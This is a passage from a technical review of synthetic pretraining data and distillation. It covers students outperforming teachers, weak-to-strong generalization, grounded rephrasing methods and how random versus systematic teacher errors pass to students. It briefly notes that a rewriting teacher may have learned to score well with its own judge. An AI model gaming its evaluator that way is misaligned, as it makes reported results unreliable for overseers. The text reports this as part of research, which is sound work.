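Selection is harder to get from language models, because a developer who sends the same questions to several teachers gets the same number of answers from each. For selection to happen, the teachers would have to decline questions they can't answer, but guessing raises their scores on the usual benchmarks.

The generalization test used two-step questions. If one expert knows which town Marrant was born in and another knows which country that town is in, a student that learned from both could name her country of birth. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both facts. They then asked it two-step questions for which no single expert knew both. The experts made no mistakes in this test.

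The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut that involved no reasoning. The score rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training. Varying the wording of the single facts raised it to 37 percent, but varying the wording of the two-step examples made no difference. When the model could write out the intermediate answer first, it got over 60 percent right, since each step was then a fact that some expert had stated.

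They explain that a student would combine facts because combining can be simpler than memorizing. Looking up two single facts in turn requires a table of about 54,500 entries, while memorizing the two-step examples requires 80,000. A learner biased toward the simplest solution would therefore look up the single facts. The low scores suggest that the Llama model had only a weak bias toward simpler solutions.

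### Learning from a single imperfect teacher

A student with only one teacher can't combine answers from several, so it can improve on its teacher only by generalizing across examples. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (Zhao, 2023) studied this in parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. The teacher was Codex, a model with 175 billion parameters, prompted with up to 50 correctly parsed sentences as examples. It parsed tens of thousands of other sentences, and a student with 220 million parameters trained on the results.

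On newspaper text, with 50 correct parses available, the student scored 77.2 out of 100 and its teacher scored 74.5. On biomedical articles, the student scored 65.6 and the teacher 62.3. The student was about 800 times smaller than the teacher. When it was trained directly on the 50 correct parses, it produced nothing meaningful.

Zhao also compared the student's parses during training with the teacher's parses that it was learning from. For some sentences, the student's parse was already better. The student learned the teacher's more accurate parses faster. Zhao suggests that this is because what it learns from a correct parse helps with many other sentences, while the teacher's mistakes were peculiar to individual sentences. In a related experiment with different teacher and student models, students trained on more parses improved on the teacher's more often.

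This suggests a way to find the teacher's mistakes without knowing the right answers. Zhao trained a student briefly and kept the half of the teacher's parses that were closest to the student's own. A second student, trained on that half, then parsed the remaining sentences. A final student trained on both sets of parses scored 78.6 on newspaper text, while training on the selected half alone gave 78.1. Both scores were better than the result of training on all of the teacher's parses.

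Students do not always surpass their teachers. A student with 60 million parameters scored 73.1, below the 74.2 of its 220-million-parameter teacher. But when the larger model trained on its own parses, its score rose to 79.2. Those parses added no new information about grammar, so the gain must have come from making the model's existing knowledge more consistent.

### Weak teachers and strong students

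A student may also know more than its teacher before the teaching begins. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers to a task, had it answer new questions, and trained a much larger model on those answers. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student closed, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

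$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}},$$

where "weak" is the teacher's score, "weak-to-strong" is the student's, and "strong ceiling" is what the student scores when it trains on correct answers. In one of the experiments, an old image classifier that was right 56.6 percent of the time taught a stronger one. The student reached 64.2 percent, and with correct labels it reached 74.9. It therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or about 42 percent.

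Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting that Burns and colleagues tried, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks with two possible answers, the largest students often recovered over half of the gap between their teacher's accuracy and the accuracy they reached when trained on correct answers. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 percent of this gap when they were close in size to their teachers, and almost none of it with the smallest teachers. When predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10 percent.

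The students also copied some of their teachers' errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy was at its peak would have recovered a further 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. Larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

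Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the added term raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

One explanation for how students surpass their teachers is that the teacher only has to show the student which task to do, not how to do it, and the student can then use abilities from its pretraining. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes the result in terms of complementary knowledge. A student that is right 60 percent of the time can reach 75 percent with a teacher that is right 70 percent of the time, because the two know different things.

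Most theoretical work since then concerns why the student does not copy the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual proposed explanations: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or training stops before the student has absorbed the errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews results in which the student improves more when it fits the teacher's answers less closely. In the simplified model of *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student can outperform its teacher because pretraining gave it internal features better suited to the task.

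Later experiments support the importance of pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of saved copies of language models from different stages of pretraining and found that the ability to surpass a weak teacher appeared fairly abruptly during pretraining. Their theory also predicts that a student improves at first and then stops at a limit set by the teacher's bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) uses a different framework and similarly concludes that if the teacher's answers are biased, the student's estimate does not converge on the truth even with unlimited data.

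A student has also surpassed its teacher in on-policy distillation. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a student only on mathematics, with a small specialist model as the teacher, and then tested both on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ordinary distillation raised the student's score from 38.9 to 54.4 percent, above the teacher's 51.8, and a modified method raised it to 56.5. On a test of following instructions, ordinary distillation lowered the student's score from 26.3 to 25.9, a change too small to mean much, while the modified method raised it to 27.0.

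According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students of weak teachers still lag behind students trained on correct answers, and the damage from wrong answers grows sharply when the questions a student is asked after training differ from those it was trained on.

### Facts that no source knows

Chess moves, sentence structures and answers to classification tasks depend on regularities that recur across examples. If the student's sources don't contain Marrant's birth year, the student can't work it out from what it learns about other people, because the year doesn't follow from any such regularity. Suppose that a hundred teachers each guess her birth year at random from a hundred candidates. Their average gives each year a probability of 1 percent, so the student's most likely answer is right one time in a hundred.

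If one of the hundred teachers knows that the year is 1947, their average prediction gives 1947 a probability of about 2 percent and every other year just under 1 percent. A student trained on all the teachers' soft labels could in principle pick out the right year. But if each teacher contributes a single written answer, 1947 gets about two votes, and some wrong year will almost always get three or more by chance. The student's most likely answer will then usually be wrong. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming unlimited data.

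The success with invented facts is consistent with this limit. If 100 experts each know a random 20 percent of the network, about 20 of them know any given fact, and there is almost no chance that none does. If each knew a random 1 percent, about 37 percent of the facts (0.99 to the power of 100) would be unknown to all of them, and no method of combining their statements would recover a fact that could not be inferred from others. Zhang and colleagues make a similar reservation about chess, where they claim to have shown that errors can be removed, but not that a model can discover moves no expert could have found.

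A student can therefore become much more skilled without learning new facts. The student that improved on GPQA-Diamond had trained only on mathematics, so it probably didn't learn new facts about chemistry or biology, but became better at reasoning with facts it had already learned.

A student can also correct its teacher using what it learned in pretraining, which can include facts that the teacher lacks. Burns and colleagues note that their students had probably seen many of the tested science questions in some form during pretraining, which may make their results too optimistic. A student that read Marrant's correct birth year, 1947, in pretraining might keep to it when its teacher writes 1952, especially if training rewards confidence in its own answers. The same reward would also help a student that had read 1952 in pretraining to keep that error when its teacher was right.

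## The view that rewriting real documents keeps errors out

A student can't inherit an error its teacher never writes, so a developer may try to make the teacher's task easier. A teacher that writes about Ilse Marrant from memory may get her birth year wrong. If the developer supplies an article about her and asks for a new version, the teacher only has to copy the year. People who favour this approach argue that inherited error depends mostly on how the text is generated, and that even a teacher with little knowledge can write accurate training text. The experiment in which GPT-4o checked answers against a television manual also supports this view.

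In *free generation*, the teacher receives only a topic or a prompt, so its facts come from memory. The best-known example is the textbook-style text used to train phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2023 whose test scores matched those of much larger models. Cosmopedia, an open dataset from 2024, reproduced the method. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made their own version by picking keywords at random from web pages and having a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write textbook chapters about them. They note that the developers of a later phi model acknowledged that such text is weakly grounded in fact and may increase hallucination.

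In *grounded rephrasing*, the teacher rewrites a real document or turns it into questions and answers. Maini and colleagues helped popularize this method in 2024 by having a language model rewrite web pages in several styles, including Wikipedia's.

### Where a new claim can enter

Suppose the source passage reads: "Ilse Marrant, born in 1947, measured the silt that the Orlen carries in flood. Engineers later used her figures to site two dams." The table gives invented examples of what a teacher might write, with italics for claims the passage doesn't support.

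| Method | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Free generation, from the prompt "Write about the hydrologist Ilse Marrant" | Ilse Marrant, *born in 1952*, *trained in Vienna* and became known for *her studies of groundwater*. |
| Rephrasing the passage | Marrant was born in 1947. Her measurements of silt in the flooding Orlen helped engineers to site two dams, *which ended the floods*. |
| Turning the passage into a question and answer | When did Marrant begin her measurements? *In 1971.* |

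When a teacher model generates text freely, it can get any detail wrong, and nothing in the prompt would correct it. A teacher rewriting a document can introduce new claims when it adds an explanation, links two facts, or answers a question the passage leaves open.

Small models often add unsupported claims even when given a document to rewrite. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo2-1B-Instruct, turn 1,000 web documents into other formats, such as questions with answers. Only 34.8 percent of the results were faithful to their document. Another 57.0 percent contained a wrong or unsupported answer, and the rest asked off-topic questions.

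### Rewarding a teacher for staying close to its source

Yu and Xiong's remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the teacher writes several versions of a document and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. They developed two systems. The first, which they describe in Yu and Xiong (2026), *RePro*, only rephrases documents. For a document $x$ and a new version $x'$, the reward is

$$r(x,x') = 3\,[Q(x')-Q(x)] + \mathbf{1}[S(x,x')\ge 0.65] + \mathbf{1}[\text{same structure}] + \mathbf{1}[\,|x'|\le 1.25\,|x|\,].$$

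Here $Q$ is a quality score from a small model that grades text on 13 criteria, such as coherence. $S$ is BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing a language model's internal representations of their words. Each $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages additions by withholding a point from any version more than a quarter longer than the original.

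With this reward, the rewritten texts had an average similarity of 0.75 to their sources, compared with 0.69 for a model that received only a prompt. When Yu and Xiong left out the similarity term, the average fell to 0.56. When they removed all three faithfulness terms, the quality score rose quickly during training, but the texts became less similar to the originals and diverged from them in structure and length.

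Their second system, SynPro, both rephrases and reformats. A rephrased text now gets its faithfulness reward only if it passes all three tests, and a separately trained model judges whether each reformatted text is faithful. Rewarding quality alone lowered the similarity of rephrased texts to their sources from 0.68 before training to 0.52, while the full reward raised it to 0.75. The share of reformatted texts that were faithful, however, rose from 34.8 to 55.0 percent even without a faithfulness reward, and to 96.1 percent with one.

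None of the terms in RePro's formula depends directly on whether a claim is true. If a teacher changed 1947 to 1952 in a long biography, the quality, structure and length scores would stay the same, and the similarity score would barely change. Yu and Xiong also checked 30,000 of RePro's rewrites and found that the rewrites supported 95 percent of the key points in the originals. This check measures how much of the source survives one rewrite (losses may add up over many), but it would not detect a falsehood added alongside the original facts.

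SynPro's test for reformatted text is better suited to this because the judge checks for unsupported answers. However, the same judge supplied both the training reward and the 96.1 percent figure, so the teacher may partly have learned to score well with that judge. An independent comparison of names in the texts with names in their sources found a smaller improvement. The match was above 80 percent in 76 percent of SynPro's texts, compared with 62 percent of the untrained model's texts.

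Students also did better on benchmarks when their teachers had received the faithfulness reward. In an experiment with a 400-million-parameter student, leaving out this reward lowered the average score on nine tests from 50.3 to 48.5 percent. Most of the loss was in common-sense reasoning, where the average fell from 45.6 to 42.7 percent. On the three tests of world knowledge, the average fell only from 59.8 to 58.9 percent. Faithful text seems to make better training data, but these results are weak evidence that it makes students more accurate about facts.

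Departing from the source can even improve a student's factual knowledge if the teacher has broad, accurate knowledge. In the RePro study, Yu and Xiong also had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write questions and answers about web documents, with no faithfulness reward. A student trained on this data scored 23.0 on world knowledge, compared with 21.2 for RePro's student, on a scale where random guessing scores 0. RePro's student had the higher average across all 22 tasks, 21.7 to 20.8. Yu and Xiong suspect the first student learned facts from the larger model's memory. If so, some of the claims that the documents didn't support were true, and a strict faithfulness reward would have removed them along with the false ones.

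### Evidence from loss and benchmark scores

Kang and colleagues compared rephrased and textbook-style text more directly. They used the same Mistral model to write both, so differences in teacher ability can't explain the results. They trained over 1,000 student models of up to 3 billion parameters and measured the models' loss on 14 kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles.

Students trained only on textbook-style text had a notably higher loss than students trained on ordinary web pages. Rephrased text alone worked about as well as web pages. With large amounts of training data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web pages alone. Students trained on one-third textbook-style text overtook those trained only on web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but students trained on two-thirds textbook-style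 text did not.

This fits the view that grounding matters, but it doesn't show that false claims caused the difference. A student model trained on a textbook with no mistakes could still have a high loss on varied text, because the textbook's style and vocabulary are narrower than the web's.

If the teacher mainly has to copy facts, a larger teacher should add little. Kang and colleagues found that students of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did better than students of a 3-billion-parameter one. A 70-billion-parameter teacher brought no further gain, and it made results worse for Wikipedia-style rewrites. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found a similar pattern with Gemma 3 models that turned web pages into maths problems. Students of the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 15.3 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.8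 for students of the 270-million-parameter model and 14.8 for students of the 27-billion-parameter one. Training on DCLM, a filtered collection that was the best web text they tested, also gave 13.8.

Niklaus and colleagues used these findings to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, produced it by rewriting web pages as tables, lists of questions, tutorials and maths problems. Students trained on any one of these four formats, mixed with web text, scored higher than students trained on any existing synthetic dataset in the comparison.

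These benchmark scores don't measure whether the teacher's text is true. When Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 of SmolLM2's maths problems, only 68 percent had complete solutions, whereas all of those by a Qwen3 model of the same size did. Students trained on SmolLM2's text still scored higher, apparently because it was more varied. The maths format can also lead the teacher to make up numbers when a page contains no suitable ones. Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of the improvement in scores may come from training text that looks like the tests. The table format, for example, raised scores on one reading test by 18.7 points.

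In a comparison of existing datasets, the freely generated Cosmopedia averaged 10.3, almost the same as the 10.0 for SYNTH, which is grounded in Wikipedia articles. Both scored well below filtered web text. However, students trained on SYNTH describe many of its subjects accurately, which the average largely fails to reflect.

### Errors in documents with real seeds

Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, used an automated audit to check real and synthetic documents, 10,000 of each kind, for factual errors such as invented entities and relations that contradict reality. The audit found errors in 1.8 percent of real documents, 15.1 percent of synthetic documents from a teacher trained on 12 million documents, and 8.7 percent of those from a teacher trained on 60 million. Doubling the size of the teacher trained on 60 million documents, to 6 billion parameters, reduced the rate to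 6.5 percent.

Each synthetic document started from a real one, but the teacher was not meant to preserve what the real one stated, so these figures are weaker evidence against grounding than they seem. Yang paired documents on similar subjects in the training data, then trained the teacher to write the second document of each pair when given the first. The teacher then wrote new documents from real ones, and a student trained on both. Yang calls the method synthetic bootstrapped pretraining because the teacher learns only from the data available to the student.

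Yang's explanation of why the method works also shows why errors can enter. Suppose that the two documents in a pair, $d_1$ and $d_2$, come from a shared concept $c$, such as belly dancing. Then

$$P(d_2\mid d_1)=\int P(d_2\mid c)\,P(c\mid d_1)\,dc.$$

The seed, $d_1$, appears only in the second factor, where it helps the teacher model work out the concept. Once the concept is fixed, the new document doesn't depend on the seed. In one case, the seed was a profile of a belly-dancing instructor in Britain, and the new document was a general introduction to belly dancing.

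In another case, the seed was a web post about coffeehouses in San Diego, which named Café Lestat as an example of good coffee in the hands of average baristas. One synthetic version called the café a standout with amazing baristas. It also said that San Diego had just under 100 coffee shops, almost half of them on one avenue, a claim that does not appear in the part of the post that Yang reproduces.

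The audit therefore measures something close to free generation, prompted by a whole document instead of a short topic. It is good evidence that a seed document alone doesn't keep errors out, but weak evidence about faithful rewriting. Its rates are the share of documents that contain errors, so they can't be compared with the share of individual claims that are false. Larger teachers probably helped here because the teacher had to supply most of the facts. Loss and benchmark scores might not have shown that improvement.

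Yang also describes EntiGraph, a method that keeps the teacher closer to its source. The teacher lists the people, places, ideas and other entities in a document, then explains how pairs and groups of three are related in that document. GPT-4 Turbo used this method to expand 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. After training on the result, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model correctly answered 56.2 percent of multiple-choice questions about the texts without access to the texts themselves, up from 39.5 percent before training. Repeatedly paraphrasing the same texts brought much smaller gains, and training on the originals alone lowered the model's score.

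EntiGraph works partly because the teacher states things that the source only implies. If one sentence connects A with B and another connects B with C, the teacher can write about the connection between A and C. In Yang's mathematical model of the method, all such inferences are correct, but a real teacher can get them wrong. To find out how often this happened, the researchers compared 150 randomly chosen sentences with the sources. They judged 53 percent to be subjective, such as interpretations of a story, and found support for 94.4 percent of the rest. This is encouraging, but they could check only about 70 sentences, and they had developed the method themselves.

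Summaries written by the students provide some further evidence. The researchers asked models to summarize the articles from memory, then had GPT-4 split the summaries into claims and check them against the articles. When asked for longer summaries, a model trained on the original articles added mostly false claims, while the EntiGraph student added many true and important claims and only a few false ones. The EntiGraph student's training text was about 350 times longer than the originals, though, so its advantage may come from the amount and variety of text. The test also didn't include a student trained on text that a teacher had written about the same articles without seeing them.

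### SYNTH and its factual precision

The strongest claims for grounding come from *It's All Training* (2026), which introduces SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens from the company Pleias and its academic partners. The paper argues that teacher models using EntiGraph can add claims absent from the source. It makes a similar objection to Active Reading, a method by Lin and colleagues that lets a model choose how to study a document. That method has no separate step to verify facts. The paper concludes that student models trained on SYNTH should be more accurate than those trained on either web text or unverified synthetic text.

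SYNTH starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other pages. A leading language model provides examples from which two smaller models learn their tasks. One writes 100 questions or requests about each passage. The other receives each question, the passage and a similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Students train on the results without first training on web text. The dataset also contains arithmetic, creative writing and other exercises, some of which don't depend on an article.

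The second passage adds variety, but it also lets the teacher connect two subjects that neither article connects. The main description of the pipeline does not mention checking the answers against the passages afterward, which would be a separate safeguard. Some of the objections to EntiGraph therefore also apply to SYNTH.

To test the students, the researchers asked what they knew about the subjects of 500 of the seed articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 split each reply into *atomic claims*, which are single checkable statements, and compared them with the article. *Factual precision* is the share of checkable claims that the article supports:

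$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{supported}}{\text{supported}+\text{contradicted}}.$$

A claim that the article doesn't settle counts as inconclusive and doesn't affect precision. The table gives results for the largest SYNTH students, their competitors, and the smallest SYNTH student.

| Model | Training tokens | Supported (%) | Contradicted (%) | Inconclusive (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
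| SYNTH student, 56 million parameters | 180 billion | 16.3 | 21.7 | 61.9 | 42.9 |
| SYNTH student, 0.6 billion | 158 billion | 42.1 | 11.0 | 47.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | about 36 trillion | 31.1 | 16.3 | 52.6 | 65.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | about 5 trillion | 27.3 | 8.0 | 64.7 | 77.4 |
| SYNTH student, 13 billion (1 billion active) | 50 billion | 46.0 | 10.3 | 43.6 | 81.7 |
| OLMoE, 7 billion (1 billion active) | about 5.1 trillion | 33.1 | 7.0 | 59.9 | 82.6 |
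| DeepSeek-MoE, 16 billion (2.8 billion active) | about 2 trillion | 36.9 | 7.6 | 55.5 | 82.9 |

"Active" refers to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The 0.6-billion-parameter SYNTH student was far more precise than the Qwen3 model of the same size, although Qwen3 trained on more than 200 times as much text. The largest SYNTH student did well for its small amount of training, but OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE were slightly more precise. The differences among these three models are about one point, within the margin of error. *It's All Training* nevertheless claims SYNTH students came first on precision at every size.

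The largest SYNTH student stands out more for the share of its claims that the article supports. This comparison favours it, because the reference article is also the source of its training text. If a web-trained model correctly states something it learned elsewhere, the claim may count as inconclusive. The largest SYNTH student also had a higher share of contradicted claims than OLMoE or DeepSeek-MoE.

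The smallest student was trained on the same dataset, yet the articles contradicted more of its claims than they supported. It invented facts even though its training text was grounded, probably because a model that small can't store enough of that text.

The researchers then questioned the models on 600 Wikipedia articles that were not among the seeds. The largest SYNTH student declined to answer for 67 percent of them, compared with 20 percent of the seed articles. When it did answer, its precision fell from 82 to 62 percent. OLMoE declined for only 7 percent and kept a precision of 81 percent, which the researchers attribute to the wider coverage of web text.

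This is good evidence that the SYNTH student's accuracy depends on the facts in its training data. If it were precise only because it made safe, general statements, its precision should have been about the same for new subjects. The student also tends to refuse when it lacks the facts, but its refusals are far from reliable. It still answered for a third of the new subjects, and the articles contradicted 38 percent of its checkable claims about them.

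Grounding doesn't produce those refusals, because a teacher that always has the right passage never needs to admit ignorance. The SYNTH researchers therefore made 20 percent of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply. They attribute part of the students' advantage in precision to this training. Without such examples, grounded text might well have made the students hallucinate more about unfamiliar subjects.

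SYNTH's other comparisons don't isolate grounding either. The researchers trained two more students of 0.6 billion parameters, one on the English Wikipedia and one on educational web documents. Even after both had some extra training in answering questions, the SYNTH student scored 11 to 17 points higher on average in two groups of benchmarks. But SYNTH differs from these texts in its wording, questions, written-out reasoning and refusals, and the published precision results don't include the two students. Removing the written-out reasoning from SYNTH hardly changed the student's recall of facts but lowered its score on a test of truthfulness by 9.1 points.

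To isolate the effect of grounding, an experiment would have one teacher answer the same questions once with the passage and once from memory, keeping the number of refusals equal. It would then train a student on each set of answers and compare the students' factual precision. SynPro comes closer to this than SYNTH because it changed only the reward for faithfulness, but it measured benchmark scores, not factual precision. The evidence that grounding reduces errors in the teacher's text is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the student more truthful.

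### Errors and gaps in the sources

A faithful rewrite of an article repeats the article's errors. If the article on Marrant wrongly gives 1952 as her birth year, RePro and SynPro would reward a teacher for keeping the error, and SYNTH's precision test would count it as a supported claim. Because SYNTH's teacher writes 100 questions about each passage, the wrong year could also reach the student in many different forms. Varied repetition helped the EntiGraph student learn what was in its books, and would presumably help a student learn a mistake too.

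Developers can reduce this risk by choosing reliable sources, but a smaller collection covers fewer subjects. For about 40,000 of its less important articles, SYNTH uses only the opening summary. *It's All Training* describes the collection as a hard limit on what its student models can learn, and notes that training a model on articles about elephants does not teach it about giraffes.

Adding ordinary web text can fill the gaps, and Kang et al. and Niklaus et al. both found that such mixtures usually work better than synthetic text alone. But web text contains its writers' mistakes, and language models may have written some of the pages from memory.

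## Which errors students correct: random or systematic

People who expect students to inherit errors and people who expect students to correct them often have different kinds of error in mind. A *random error* varies between samples or questions without a pattern. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai. A *systematic error* recurs in the same form or follows a rule that a student could learn. A teacher makes a systematic error if it answers "1952" most of the time when asked when Ilse Marrant was born, or if it estimates birth years by subtracting 25 from the year of a person's first publication.

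### Why scattered errors cancel

A student that gives its most likely answer can be right even when most of its teacher's answers are wrong, as long as the errors are spread across many different wrong answers. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, the student will repeat it.

Collecting more answers makes either outcome more certain. If the teacher gives year $a$ with probability $p_a$ and year $b$ with probability $p_b$, then in $n$ independent answers

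$$\text{average lead of } a \text{ over } b = n(p_a-p_b), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{n\,[\,p_a+p_b-(p_a-p_b)^2\,]}.$$

If each answer has a 0.6 probability of giving the false year, 1952, and a 0.2 probability of giving the true year, 1947, the false year leads by 40 on average after 100 answers, with a standard deviation of 8. After 10,000 answers it leads by 4,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 80. Because the lead grows faster than its standard deviation, chance is less likely to reverse it as the number of answers increases.

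A teacher can make both random and systematic errors. Suppose that on 70 percent of questions, it gives the right answer 80 percent of the time and scattered wrong answers otherwise. On the other 30 percent, it gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the right answer 20 percent of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. Its sampled answers are right 62 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The table compares these answers with those of a student that has learned the teacher's frequencies and always gives the most likely answer.

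| | Teacher's sampled answers (%) | Student's most likely answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62 | 70 |
| The recurring wrong answer | 18 | 30 |
| Scattered wrong answers | 20 | 0 |

The student is 8 points more accurate than the answers it trained on, and it no longer makes scattered errors. But on the 30 percent of questions with a recurring wrong answer, it gives that answer every time, while the teacher gives it 60 percent of the time. This consistency makes the errors harder to notice. Someone who asks the teacher one of these questions twice will get the same falsehood both times in only 36 percent of cases, and getting different answers might make them suspicious.

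This is the low-temperature effect behind the denoising theorem, so a student that samples in proportion to what it learned would stay at 62 percent. The effect also requires several answers to each question. If the developer collects only one answer per person and the year for Marrant is wrong, the data has no correct answers to outweigh it, even if the teacher's wrong birth years follow no pattern across people. A student can correct errors that vary randomly across questions when it is learning a skill such as parsing, but not when it is learning an arbitrary fact.

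### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

In these examples the student only follows frequencies and has no preference for the truth. *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training adds such a preference. Its models were trained from scratch on step-by-step maths solutions, half of them wrong. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution.

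One of the problems was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the version with random errors, a program changed one step to something plausible but wrong, so the solution might end in 2x + 11. In the version with coherent errors, the program applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type. One such rule was a(b + c) = ab + c, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5.

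To measure preference, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program could have produced for a problem and calculated

$$\text{share of the correct solution} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct})+\sum_i p(\text{wrong}_i)},$$

where $p$ is the trained model's probability for each solution. Half the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that only matched frequencies would score 50 percent, however it divided the other half among the wrong ones. A higher score means that the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency warrants.

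For the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0 percent against random errors. The share was 59.4 percent in a second corpus, where each problem appeared with only a right or only a wrong solution. Models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution over errors that followed the main coherent false rules. On the second corpus, for example, the correct solution's share was 50.1 percent for the 86-million-parameter model.

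A false rule that always applies helps the model with later problems as much as a correct rule does, whereas an unpredictable error teaches it nothing it can reuse. Krestnikov interprets this as compression, since a model can encode rule-governed solutions more briefly than a list of exceptions, but acknowledges that the experiments did not measure this directly. The false rules didn't need to be consistent with one another. In one test with the smallest models, addition always came out one too high and subtraction two too low, so neither operation reversed the other. The models preferred the correct solution in 49.0 percent of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance.

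The models' preference against random errors persisted when those errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four different wrong solutions for each correct one, a model that matched the frequencies would give the correct solution 20 percent, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1 percent. The models showed no such preference against coherent errors. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rules, the smallest models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, and when 80 percent did, they preferred it in 90 percent.

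Below 86 million parameters, the evidence that models prefer correct solutions is mixed. On the main corpus with random errors, the three smaller models gave the correct solution only 18.6, 31.6 and 44.1 percent of the probability. These figures don't show that the models preferred wrong answers, because a model that can't do the mathematics also puts probability on them. In a related test, after training on correct solutions alone, the smallest model put about 36 percent of the probability on wrong answers, compared with 0.3 percent for the largest. On the second corpus, the preference for correct solutions was visible at 12 million parameters.

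### Why pairwise tests overstate the preference

The usual test shows a model one correct and one incorrect solution and records which one it rates as more probable. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each of ten wrong ones 5 percent. This model is as likely to be wrong as right, but the correct solution wins every comparison because each comparison includes only one of the ten wrong ones. When errors follow a single coherent rule, there is only one wrong solution, so the test doesn't favor the correct one in this way. The test therefore exaggerates the difference between random and coherent errors.

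For the 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution won 87.4 percent of comparisons. Krestnikov also reports a result of 77.6 percent on a pairwise test where the full measure gives 59.0 percent. Pairwise tests therefore exaggerated the distance from 50 percent by a factor of three to four.

The first version of the paper relied on these tests, and the latest version withdraws three of its claims:

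- **A more complicated set of false rules strengthens the preference for truth.** As the number of false rules rose from one to ten, with a random choice among them for each problem, the correct solution's success in pairwise tests rose from 46.6 to 88.3 percent. But its share of the total probability fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent.
- **Coherent errors do better than the truth.** The wrong solutions had been slightly shorter on average, which favoured them. The apparent advantage disappeared once Krestnikov controlled for length.
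- **The preference appears at every model size.** On the main corpus, the full measure finds it only at 86 million parameters.

The result for one coherent false rule also remains unexplained. In an experiment that varied how many constants a false rule contained, the model with 86 million parameters still gave the correct solution 55.6 percent of the time when the rule had only one constant. Consistency alone evidently doesn't guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the true one, and Krestnikov leaves open which other properties matter.

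These corrections weaken the evidence that training favours truth, but they matter less for a student that gives its most likely answer. Such a student does better when the probability of error is spread across many wrong answers, whether or not it prefers the truth. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write solutions by choosing the most likely next character each time, the model trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of problems, and the model trained with coherent errors 35.5 percent. At 12 million parameters the figures were 46.7 and 31.7 percent, although the full measure showed no preference for the truth on the main corpus at that size. Scattering the errors may be enough to explain these results, as in the example where the student reached 70 percent.

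### Errors with a learnable pattern

A teacher's errors can be systematic even when they look different. For example, a teacher that estimates birth years from publication dates will give many different wrong years, but a student can learn the method that produced them. Krestnikov tested the effect of a learnable pattern by varying only how the wrong answers in the corpus were chosen from many possible ones.

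In the simplest pattern, the error depended on the last digit of one chosen number in the problem. A fixed table listed an amount for each of the ten possible digits, and the program added that amount to the correct product. If the entry for 3 were 7, for example, 13 × 24 would become 319 instead of 312. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits to choose the table entry. Another used the sum of all the numbers in the problem to choose from the full set of wrong answers, and none of the models learned this rule, even though it was fixed.

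The next table shows the correct answer's share for models with 474 million parameters on new problems. A model that only matched frequencies would score between 50 and 51.3 percent.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share (%) |
|---|---|
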